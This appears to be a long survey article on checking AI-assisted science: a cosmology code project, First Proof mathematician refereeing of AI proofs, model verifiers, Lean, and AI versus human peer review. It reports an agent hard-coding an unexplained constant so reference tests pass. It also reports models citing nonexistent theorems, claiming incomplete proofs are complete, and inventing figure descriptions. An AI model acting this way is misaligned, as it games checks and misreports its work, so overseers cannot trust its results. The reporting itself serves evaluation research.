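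The tests of CLAX-PT had a similar weakness. They covered hundreds of points, but all for the cosmology that the agent had used to choose 0.27. In another cosmology, matter clusters more or less strongly and Σ changes, so there is no reason to expect the patch to keep cancelling the defect. A program that is right for only one cosmology is of little use for finding which cosmology matches the data.

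Asking the agent whether 0.27 appears anywhere in CLASS-PT exposed the patch. The agent correctly answered that it does not, but it had not asked this itself. The supervision also included setting the number to zero, which pushed the errors above 1% even in the simpler case without redshift distortions. This showed that the agreement depended on the number, which made its origin important. It did not by itself show that the number was wrong, because deleting a correct term would also spoil the match. The agent then derived the direction-dependent damping from the CLASS-PT code and removed 0.27.

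Some fitted numbers are legitimate. The theory contains coefficients whose values it cannot predict, such as those describing how closely galaxies follow the underlying matter. Cosmologists estimate these values from data, but the theory determines where the coefficients appear in the formulas. The theory had no place for the 0.27 in its formulas, and the agent had hard-coded it.

*From Experiments to Expertise* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar case in materials physics. Claude Opus 4.6 was calculating how strongly iron's magnetism deflects an electric current, for which the literature value is about −751 siemens per centimetre. The model got −771.5 and recommended the setting that had given the closest match, an energy limit of 17 electronvolts. The limit should be well above about 17.5 for this calculation, and the match was close only because errors happened to cancel.

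The same model found this mistake in a separate review session, where it had structured guidance, the results for several other settings and official tutorial files that contradicted the recommendation. It therefore had more help than a model that is only told to look again. But in all six later sessions on iron, the agent still copied the flagged value from the record of the best earlier result.

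### What reference tests can miss

A reference test can miss errors if it checks only a single point or if the reference itself is wrong. *FUSION* (Lei, 2026) presents a set of instructions that help agents run 20 nuclear-physics programs. Many of these programs come with sample output, and reproducing it shows that the installation works. This test cannot reveal a mistake in a program's physics, because the sample output contains the same mistake.

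A program that passes its installation tests can still be given the wrong input. One program calculates the size of a collision from the radii of both particles, while a widely used model of the nuclear force uses only the target's radius. For a neutron hitting zirconium-90, the cube roots of the mass numbers are 1 and 4.48, so entering the model's values unchanged makes every radius 5.48/4.48 times the correct value, or 22% too large. The program still prints a smooth, plausible curve without a warning.

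A test can even pass when the new code doesn't do the calculation itself. In *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends*, Bovy (2026) had Claude extend a library that calculates the motions of stars so that it could run on two newer computing systems. An early version of one part converted its inputs back to the old system, calculated the answer there and converted the result to the new system. Every value was right, but Bovy rejected the code in review. Bovy and an agent later traced where the tests sent data back to the old system and found that 220 tests (5.3%) did so without good reason.

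Comparing two programs can also uncover mistakes in the older one. Bovy's project led to 40 sets of fixes to the existing library. When the results differ, someone still has to establish which program is right.

Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, recommends breaking the code on purpose, for example by reversing a "less than" sign, to see whether a test fails. Lei likewise switched off safeguards one at a time. For one of the 20 programs, checks of this kind and reviews by a second model found 30 defects in the instructions and scripts, none of them by reading alone. But this method would not have exposed 0.27. Changing the number would have made the tests fail, which would have shown only that they detect a change, not that the original formula was right.

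### Supervision rules

Nguyen credits three practices with catching what the reference tests missed. The paper's own account suggests that each needs some qualification.

- **Test several cosmologies.** A second cosmology could expose a number fitted to the first. Such tests were part of the project from the start, yet they did not catch 0.27. The question and the zero test did. Tests at several points help only if they run before the agent's change is accepted.
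- **Keep a shared log.** Each new session could read what earlier ones had tried. After the agent solved the grid problem on the third day, no later session returned to it. But the log did not stop 33 sessions of work on the wrong design, because each attempt was slightly different. Nguyen therefore added a rule to call in a person after 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement. By Nguyen's estimate, this would have exposed the problem at session 30 instead of session 56.
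- **Allow no unexplained corrections.** Every tuned number must correspond to something in the theory. Nguyen suggests making this check automatic, by asking where each new number comes from and setting it to an extreme value before accepting the change.

The need for several test points also came up in the project that CLAX-PT builds on. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the radiation left over from the Big Bang. For a while, the agent tested the program on only one cosmology. It also spent hours on mistakes that a cosmologist would have noticed at once. Within a few days, the program's main outputs agreed with the reference to within 1%, but the match was still not good enough in every situation.

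Tighter tolerances make it harder for a fitted number to pass a test. Bovy required most values to agree with the reference to about 13 digits, and the agent could loosen a tolerance only slightly, for a single test and with a stated reason. Such close agreement was possible because the new code repeated the old calculations on another system. Programs that independently approximate the same theory may agree only to about 1%, as CLASS-PT and Kobayashi and Akitsu's program do.

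Derivatives offer another check. Bovy compared them with how the old code's output changed when its inputs changed slightly, which amounts to testing at neighbouring points. In the heating example, each extra kilowatt-hour should add $0.20 to the bill, but the patched program adds almost $0.25. A similar comparison with CLASS-PT could have exposed the 0.27. Comparing CLAX-PT's derivatives only with its own outputs would not have, because both would contain the same mistake.

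Barnes observes that an agent can write thousands of lines of code in minutes, while a researcher may need days or weeks to become convinced that they are right. Barnes also recommends a supervision log that records every change to a file, whether a person or an agent made it. Such a log would have helped Nguyen, whose development log recorded the fixes but not who had proposed them.

### Supervision or a better model

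Nguyen concludes that whether the results could be trusted depended mainly on the design of the supervision, not the capability of the model. The evidence for this is limited to one project with one supervisor, and nobody repeated the work with another model or different rules. Supervision caught two serious errors, but the project doesn't show whether a better model would have avoided them.

The classification of the 15 problems relies partly on Nguyen's memory, and the transcripts of the sessions no longer exist. A second pass over the log gave the same type for every problem but the same level of human help for only 12. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the paper cannot show how often a supervisor's advice would have made things worse.

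There is some evidence that capability matters too. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini asked successive Claude models to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working one. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large sets of tests but failed on real large projects, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini may also have improved the set-up between attempts, but better supervision is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

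Carlini's experience also supports part of Nguyen's argument. Most of the effort went into the tests and the agents' working environment, and Carlini warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem unless the test is nearly perfect. Nguyen adopted the method from this project but points out that a compiler is right if the programs it produces behave correctly, whatever happens inside it. A cosmology program also has to be right for universes that no test has covered, so its formulas matter.

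Bovy's project gives some idea of what newer models can do. Between June and October 2026, successive Claude Opus models wrote almost all of the code, with Claude Fable contributing on six days. The agent worked alone for two weeks, getting 74 sets of changes through automated tests and cutting the list of expected test failures from 392 to 140. It introduced faults, but found and fixed all of them before Bovy returned. Bovy attributes the success to a clear goal that tests could verify, and thinks decisions about what to build would have been much harder to leave to the agent.

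Work by newer models still needed checking. A systematic comparison of 761 derivatives revealed nine families that were silently wrong, zero or disconnected from the input they should have depended on. One of these faults made some derivatives of a star-stream model wrong by a factor of up to 45. Bovy had written the original library and sent the agent about 2,500 messages over five months, so this did not test how a new model works without an expert.

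A more direct test would be to give newer models CLAX-PT as it stood before the redesign. Other researchers could try this because the code's history is public. Nguyen proposes comparing three kinds of help for stuck agents: a general request to reconsider, a physical idea, and a pointer to the relevant code. Adding a group that gets no help would show whether newer models question the design on their own.

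## Research proofs refereed by mathematicians

Nguyen's agent could check its cosmology program against an established one, but a new proof in research mathematics rarely has anything comparable to check it against. Someone has to follow the argument, and often only a few specialists can. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026, tests AI systems on such proofs. Its three rounds, or batches, used different problems, systems and grading rules, so their scores are not directly comparable.

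### February: ten questions and no grades

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, which they had not yet published. They posted the answers in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the answers on 13 February. They did not grade the attempts or check how much people had helped with them.

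OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions and shared its attempts on 14 February. The company at first believed that its proof for problem 2 was likely correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said that the official commentary and analysis by outside readers had led it to believe the proof was wrong. It still gave five other proofs a high chance of being correct. Staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked for clearer arguments after hearing from experts, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. They also used ChatGPT to help with verification, though OpenAI does not say whether it checked the proof for problem 2.

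The official commentary discusses the best attempts from the mathematicians' own tests of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Problem 2 is to determine whether a single function has a certain property for every member of a large family. In some attempts, the model chose a different function for each member, which is an easier problem with a known solution.

ChatGPT's best attempt at problem 2 relied on the quantity inside an integral being constant. Paul Nelson, who had set the problem, looked at the smallest case, where that quantity usually varies, so he knew the plan could not work before he found the faulty line. He then looked for the first claim that was too strong to be true and found it in a lemma (an intermediate result) labelled "standard" in the attempt.

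Mohammed Abouzaid also knew that two proofs about smoothing a surface had a gap before he found where it was. The models had adjusted the surface at every corner and along every edge without discussing whether the adjustments fit together. He read one of the proofs carefully and found a step that picks separate regions around the edges and the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner.

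### June: 39 solutions and 30 referees

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, gave each one 24 hours and allowed no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the four entrants. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call models many times to draft and check a proof. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

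According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The ten problems were harder than a random sample of research problems. The organisers had tried them on slightly weaker models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none. ProofCouncil lost its answer to problem 6 because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

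Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The solutions carried random animal names, so the referees did not know which system had written them. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out needs significant work.
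- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked where a minor flaw ends and a major one begins. The editors told them to treat a flaw as minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the reports and made one decision for each solution.

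| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Princeton team reports that technical faults corrupted at least four of its calls, so Momus's result may understate what it can do.

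### How the referees exposed four errors

Problem 4, by Larry Guth, is about maps that carry one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging any area. The task is to prove that if the first box's shortest side is much shorter than the second's, the first box's other sides must be large enough to satisfy at least one of two inequalities. No system made substantial progress.

ChatGPT's solution contained a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth and deduced the answer from it in a trivial step. All three referees recognised that the paper contains no such statement. The paper is real, so searching for its title would not have revealed the error, as with the magazine article that KPMG cited for UBS. Even without opening the paper, a reader had reason to doubt the citation, because Guth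 is unlikely to have offered the theorem as an unpublished problem if he had already published it.

Momus's solution to the same problem stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee exposed both by multiplying every side of both boxes by the same number *c*. This amounts to measuring the boxes in different units, so a true inequality must survive it. But the left sides grew by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵. Whichever side is supposed to be larger, some value of *c* makes it the smaller one. The second inequality in Guth's problem passes this test. If the first box has sides *R*₁ to *R*₄, the second has sides *S*₁ to *S*₄, and *k* is a constant, it reads

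*R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*R*₄ > *k* *S*₁*S*₂^(1/2)*S*₃^(3/2)*S*₄

The left side is a product of four lengths. The exponents on the right add up to 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4, so both sides scale as *c*⁴. The test takes about a minute and does not require following the rest of the proof.

Problem 3 can be stated in terms of coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the coins that land heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights.

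Small cases rule out many values of *p*. With two weights of 1/2 and *p* between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches *p* only if both coins land heads. This has probability *p*², which is less than *p*. With three weights of 1/3 and *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, the total reaches *p* only if at least two coins land heads. This has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is less than *p* throughout that range. For example, it is 0.352 when *p* = 0.4. Only 1/2, 1 and values up to 1/3 remain.

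The hard part is proving that the small values work. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both tried to prove it for every value up to 1/3. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers, but the referees did not find the lemmas there. They constructed a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas. ChatGPT's version of that lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. The lemma could still be true, but if a proof had been published, specialists would know it as the result that settled the conjecture.

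Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, had proved only that the inequality holds for all values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it for everything up to 1/3 could be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years, so a short proof of the whole range was a warning sign. The referees passed ProofCouncil's solution, which claimed much less. It proved the inequality for values such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 and for a further family that appears to be new.

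The error in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 was harder to see. The problem asks whether a heat equation with random noise can have more than one invariant distribution, which is a probability distribution that stays the same over time. ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held for every starting state, but it holds only for *almost* every starting state, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.

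A simpler system shows why this matters. A particle moves at random in one of two rooms with no door between them, and each room has its own invariant distribution. The first room's distribution gives the second room probability zero. Almost every starting point, as measured by that distribution, therefore leads to it, even though a second distribution exists. If *every* starting point did so, there could be no second distribution. ChatGPT replaced "almost everywhere" with "everywhere" and so assumed away the difficulty it had to resolve.

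This step is labelled the "key point" in the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error, because finding it requires knowing exactly what the cited theorem states. ProofCouncil solved the same problem differently from the human proof, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

### Long on routine steps, short on hard ones

Many referees complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones. For example, one of UCLA's proofs explains that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was mostly clear and readable, but at the crucial step it gave a vague paragraph about "standard arguments" and citations irrelevant to the claim. Momus's solution to problem 6 had no mathematical errors until the end, where it relied on an unjustified claim to conclude the proof.

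These are unsupported steps, and the detail around them makes them easy to overlook. A reader with little time could first identify what makes the problem difficult, then find where the proof deals with it. If that place contains only a citation or a word such as "standard", the rest of the proof may not matter. Some of these gaps can be filled. Two referees thought the main idea of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 was correct, but one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair the text.

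The referees also flagged missing or wrong citations in more than half of the solutions. Problem 2 came from the mathematician Richard Schwartz (not the physicist Matthew Schwartz), who had adapted it from his published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by translating his proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places and kept its labels, but never cited it. A journal would probably have immediately rejected a human author's paper for this, but the solution passed here because the mathematics was right.

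*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses this batch to argue that current AI systems for mathematics check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is new. Missing citations also make errors harder to find. In ProofCouncil's solution to problem 9, some results described as "standard" came from recent papers, and the referees had to work out which ones.

Few of the failed solutions came with a warning. According to the editors' summaries, five of the 22 contained an admission that they were incomplete:

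- ProofCouncil's solution to problem 4 made very clear that it had not proved the main result.
- UCLA's solution to problem 5 listed conditions that would settle the question and acknowledged that it had not established any of them.
- Momus's solutions to problems 2, 5 and 9 described themselves as partial, though most of the last one reads as if it were complete.

Some of the warnings from Momus may not have come from the model, because the surrounding program inserted disclaimers when a call went wrong. None of ChatGPT's five failures appears on the list, and ChatGPT described its solution to problem 5 as complete. The prompt OpenAI supplied may have contributed to this, because it told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. In the February tests, under a prompt that asked only for its best effort, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote that it could not answer problem 6 and offered a correct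 partial result instead.

### Model verifiers on the June proofs

The referee reports list errors that experts found, and such a list is usually missing when models check research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the reports to test GPT-5.5 as a verifier. The paper first came out in May 2026, and a later version added this test. Abouzaid is one of its authors.

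They dropped one system whose proofs each contained many errors, then kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, which had 24 separate errors in total. A flag counted as a catch only if it gave the right reason as well as the right place. GPT-5.5 could search the web, except for GitHub and the First Proof website, where it might have found the referee reports.

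Barkallah and colleagues compared a plain review of the whole proof with a new method in which a model first rewrites the proof as small blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, and a last step combines the results. In an example from an olympiad problem, one part of a proof shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later part treats this as meaning that all the numbers in the set have the same sign, but {1, −2} is a counterexample. With the two claims side by side in one block, the model detected the error.

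| Method | Errors caught | Flags that matched a referee's error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain review | 54% | 76% |
| Block by block | 66% | 77% |

Repeated runs raised the new method's catch rate to 71% but barely changed the plain reviewer's, which suggests that the plain reviewer missed the same errors each time. Of 24 errors, the plain reviewer caught about 13 and the best version of the new method about 17, a difference too small to establish how much the new method helps.

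The verifier was also closely related to the main model behind the proofs. The dropped system was almost certainly Momus, and the other three all relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Lu and colleagues found that verification helps least when the verifier and the solver come from the same model family, so a model from another company might catch more errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referee reports and decided which flags matched it. Some of the unmatched flags may be real errors, since a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list every other error. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to give a useful estimate of how often the verifier raises false alarms on sound work.

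*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a newer AI referee, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released about major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

In another case, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture and had OpenAI's Codex review it. OSVerify then found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. These cases show that a proof can pass review by related models and still contain a serious error. They were selected, so they do not show how often OSVerify misses an error.

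### October: nine out of ten

The third batch used ten new problems whose human proofs were at most 12 pages long, compared with eight in June. First Proof (2026) ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, and 30 experts graded the anonymous solutions, scoring correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. Correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives 0.5 as the threshold for a correct solution. The table combines the scores listed in that paper with the models named in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

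| System | Models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with others from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One model, one prompt | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's extra calls cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model did alone, so building a system around a model does not always help. Every solution from Humanize, the only system with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), contained major errors.

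The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a right proof scored 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, a system would gain by submitting only proofs that were more likely right than wrong. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five, while GPT-6 Astra submitted ten solutions and got seven right. As far as we can tell from so few problems, Siege's caution did not make its remaining answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's, but it did leave the referees with five fewer proofs to check.

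Citations improved but remained a weakness. The referees found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition, and errors are harder to find in a badly written proof.

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if its June score is counted as seven, although it passed six. The organisers presumably credited it with problem 6, which it lost to the technical fault. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* also gave the best June result as "six or seven" out of ten. Better models are a plausible reason for the higher scores, but the problems and the grading also changed, so the gain of two is not a precise measure of progress.

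### Proofs that a computer can check

With a proof checker, a referee does not need to follow every step. In the best-known one, the language Lean, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the whole proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is entirely external, and persuasive wording does not affect it.

Lean would have stopped all four errors from June. An author who uses a quoted theorem in Lean has to prove it, take it from a library of checked results or declare it as an assumption. Nobody can prove a lemma with a counterexample, or an inequality that fails when the units change. "Everywhere" and "almost everywhere" are different statements in Lean, so a proof of one does not count as a proof of the other.

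Other errors could get through Lean's check. Momus's solution to problem 10 used an invented definition of the central concept, and UCLA's solution to problem 4 proved a weaker theorem than Guth had asked for. If someone had written that definition or theorem in Lean, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof.

For example, if the formal statement of the egg problem from the MATH test leaves out the minimum of 200 eggs, Lean will accept a valid proof that the answer is 157.

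Translating research into Lean used to be too slow for routine use. Barkallah and colleagues point out that it can take experts months or years, partly because Lean's libraries lack many of the necessary definitions. Models have since begun to do this work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems. According to the company's statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then formalised them.

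According to SiliconANGLE (2026), mathematicians no longer have to trust the model's reasoning, but they must confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Confirming the statement is usually much less work than refereeing the proof, because it requires reading only the statement and the definitions behind it. Anyone can do this for OpenAI's ten results, since the Lean files are public. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, readers cannot estimate how often to expect such results, but they can still check whether these ten proofs are valid.

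Larger releases are harder for referees to keep up with. In October, OpenAI published preprints on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in frontier mathematics.

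Mismatched statements are already a practical problem. The website Left to Solve invites people to set AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems, and press reports on 1 December credited it with 2,616 solutions. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) reports that thousands of submissions that passed the mechanical check still need a further decision, and that many answered the wrong question. The post gives no exact count of the mismatched submissions, and its author is openly critical of the site.

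A person can look for such mismatches by trying small cases, as Nelson did with ChatGPT's plan in February. For the egg problem, checking whether the formal statement allows a collection of 157 eggs is enough.

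## What reviewers find in scientific papers and answers

Most scientific papers contain little that a proof checker could verify, so journals and conferences rely on reviewers to find mistakes. Reviewers are scarce. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, received 19,814 papers and needed about 80,000 reviews. Some reviewers use models to draft their reviews, and researchers have begun to measure how many errors these reviews catch.

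### 145 planted errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors proposed by a model in 55 papers submitted to this conference. Each error changed a short piece of text but left contradicting evidence elsewhere in the paper, so an attentive reader could have found it.

Two open-weight models, Mistral's Pixtral-Large and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reviewed the papers. Both were more than a year old by then. The table gives examples of five kinds of error and the share that Pixtral-Large caught when given only the text and an ordinary request for a review.

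| Kind of error | Original | Planted | Caught by Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | The method is significantly better | The method is significantly better (*p* = 0.08) | 67% |
| Number that contradicts the results | A 2.25× speed-up | A 2.5× speed-up | 36% |
| Overstated claim | Performs about as well as earlier methods | Consistently beats all earlier methods | 36% at most |
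| Reversed statement | Training and test data do not overlap | Training and test data are the same | 36% at most |
| Reversed trend | Accuracy improves with depth | Accuracy degrades with depth | 0% |

Qwen caught 28% of the invalid statistical claims, 1% of the wrong numbers and none of the reversed trends.

The statistical claims may have been the easiest to catch because the contradiction is within a single sentence. Researchers normally call a result significant only if *p* is below 0.05, so "significantly better (*p* = 0.08)" is wrong whatever the rest of the paper contains. A reviewer has to compare two passages, which may be many pages apart, to catch the other errors. Alharbi did not test this explanation, but another study is consistent with it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system caught 27%, and most of its failures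 involved inconsistent numbers or confusion about cause and effect.

The two models in Alharbi's study caught 12.1% of errors across all kinds. Adding one sentence that told them to check numbers in the abstract against the tables, and claims about figures against the figures, raised this to 22.2%, but they still missed most of the errors.

Giving the two models the figures made them worse at finding errors and led them to score the papers higher. Neither model could reliably check a claim against an image. When they received no figures, they were instructed to write "not assessable", but half of their reviews included fabricated descriptions of figures.

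The models' scores also did not reflect the papers' quality. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, but the models, reading only the text, gave every group of papers between 7.0 and 7.2.

In this experiment, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether each review had caught the errors. Alharbi rechecked 63 of those judgments and agreed with 92%, so the judging seems sound. But Pixtral-Large may have had an advantage over Qwen in finding errors it had proposed itself. The study gives no false alarm rate.

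### Newer models and missing information

Stronger models do better, though differences between the tests make it hard to tell by how much. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims and let each model name up to ten suspect passages. GPT-5, the best of the five models, found 39.1% of the errors.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports higher detection rates. The reviewing system Skepthical caught about 71% of all errors in astrophysics papers, and the best single model caught about 62%. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two open-weight models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning. This may be because they had learned to imitate ordinary reviews, which usually list few errors.

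*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* tested leading models and two commercial reviewing tools on 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, including 22 that the best one missed, but combining their reports would also combine their false alarms.

For all seven errors that no system caught, the researcher had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. A medical paper that doesn't explain how patients were assigned to groups may contain no false statements, so a reviewer has to know what such a paper should include to notice the gap. The missing thermostat in the heating bill poses the same problem.

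### How many errors journal reviewers catch

Human reviewers also miss most planted errors. In 1998, Godlee et al. took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey, no reviewer found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number found.

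Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The trial sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

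Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, in which researchers don't assign patients to treatments purely by chance. The groups may then differ from the start, as the two groups of kidney stone patients did. This was one of the most serious errors in the papers, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

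Training helped only a little. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers attended a course and others received a self-study package. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes changes in scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but six months later there was no sign of a benefit. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

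These catch rates of 25% to 33% are higher than the 12% to 22% that Alharbi measured for two older models, and lower than the best recent results. But nobody tested the reviewers and the models on the same papers. The medical reviewers had to find flaws in the design of a study, while Alharbi's models had to find statements that contradicted other parts of the paper. Journal reviewers also don't try to list every error, since one or two serious ones are enough to reject a paper.

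### Models and experts on 24 cancer papers

*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) gave people and models the same 24 studies, which bear on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. Seven specialists in fields such as oncology, pathology and virology answered detailed questions about the evidence, with three assigned to each paper. A clinician training as a scientist answered the more mechanical questions, such as whether the paper contradicted itself. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025.

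The trainee found 13 contradictions. GPT-5 found six, including five that the trainee had missed, and also reported two that were not real. Together they found 18 real contradictions, and because only one was common to both lists, there were probably others that both had missed.

Errors in the statistics or the presentation of results followed a similar pattern but were even fewer. The trainee found four. GPT-5 found one of these, a miscalculated percentage, but missed two faulty Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table. It also found three errors that the trainee had missed.

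The researchers then gave the models only the passages, tables and figures in which the trainee had found the contradictions. GPT-5 now found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical limits. The models also found six contradictions in these passages that the trainee had overlooked.

The paper attributes the earlier failures to the length of the full papers, which is plausible, but the tests also differed in other ways. In the original test, a model had to answer a 77-item questionnaire in a single reply, so it may have put little effort into each item. In the later test, someone had already located the contradictions, and every passage contained one. The later result therefore shows that the models could recognise most of these contradictions, but not how often they would wrongly flag sound passages.

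The models' written answers resembled one another more than the experts' answers did. When asked about a study's limitations, the models tended to repeat the same ones, while the experts raised different, complementary points. The models also left out the same things, such as whether the sample was large enough. In 67 of 75 answers, GPT-5 omitted something the experts had mentioned, and in 62 it added something that the paper supported but no expert had mentioned.

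This suggests that a second expert adds more new points than a second model, though the evidence is limited. The difference appeared in written answers but not in multiple-choice questions or ratings. The models also wrote much more than the experts, which gave their answers more chances to overlap.

GPT-5's ratings of the papers agreed with the experts' ratings about as closely as the experts' ratings agreed with one another, even though GPT-5 had missed 12 of the 13 contradictions. The contradictions had little effect on how reliable the papers were, so GPT-5 could miss them and still give similar ratings. Still, a rating that matches an expert's does not show that the model found the same weaknesses.

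The Gemini models often judged papers too generously. One paper used public data to compare changes in mouse populations with changes in breast cancer rates. Such a comparison can at most suggest a link, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the paper met eight of ten criteria for deciding that a microbe causes cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that it met all ten. Both models interpreted the paper correctly but drew conclusions that it could not support.

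### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied which errors scientists notice in language models' answers about research. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers on aircraft noise and on testing materials without damaging them. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, searched the papers and wrote the answers, and the two scientists commented on each one. They then worked with a third scientist, a model developer, and a specialist in human-computer interaction to sort the problems into seven categories, which cover 20 patterns of error in the final version.

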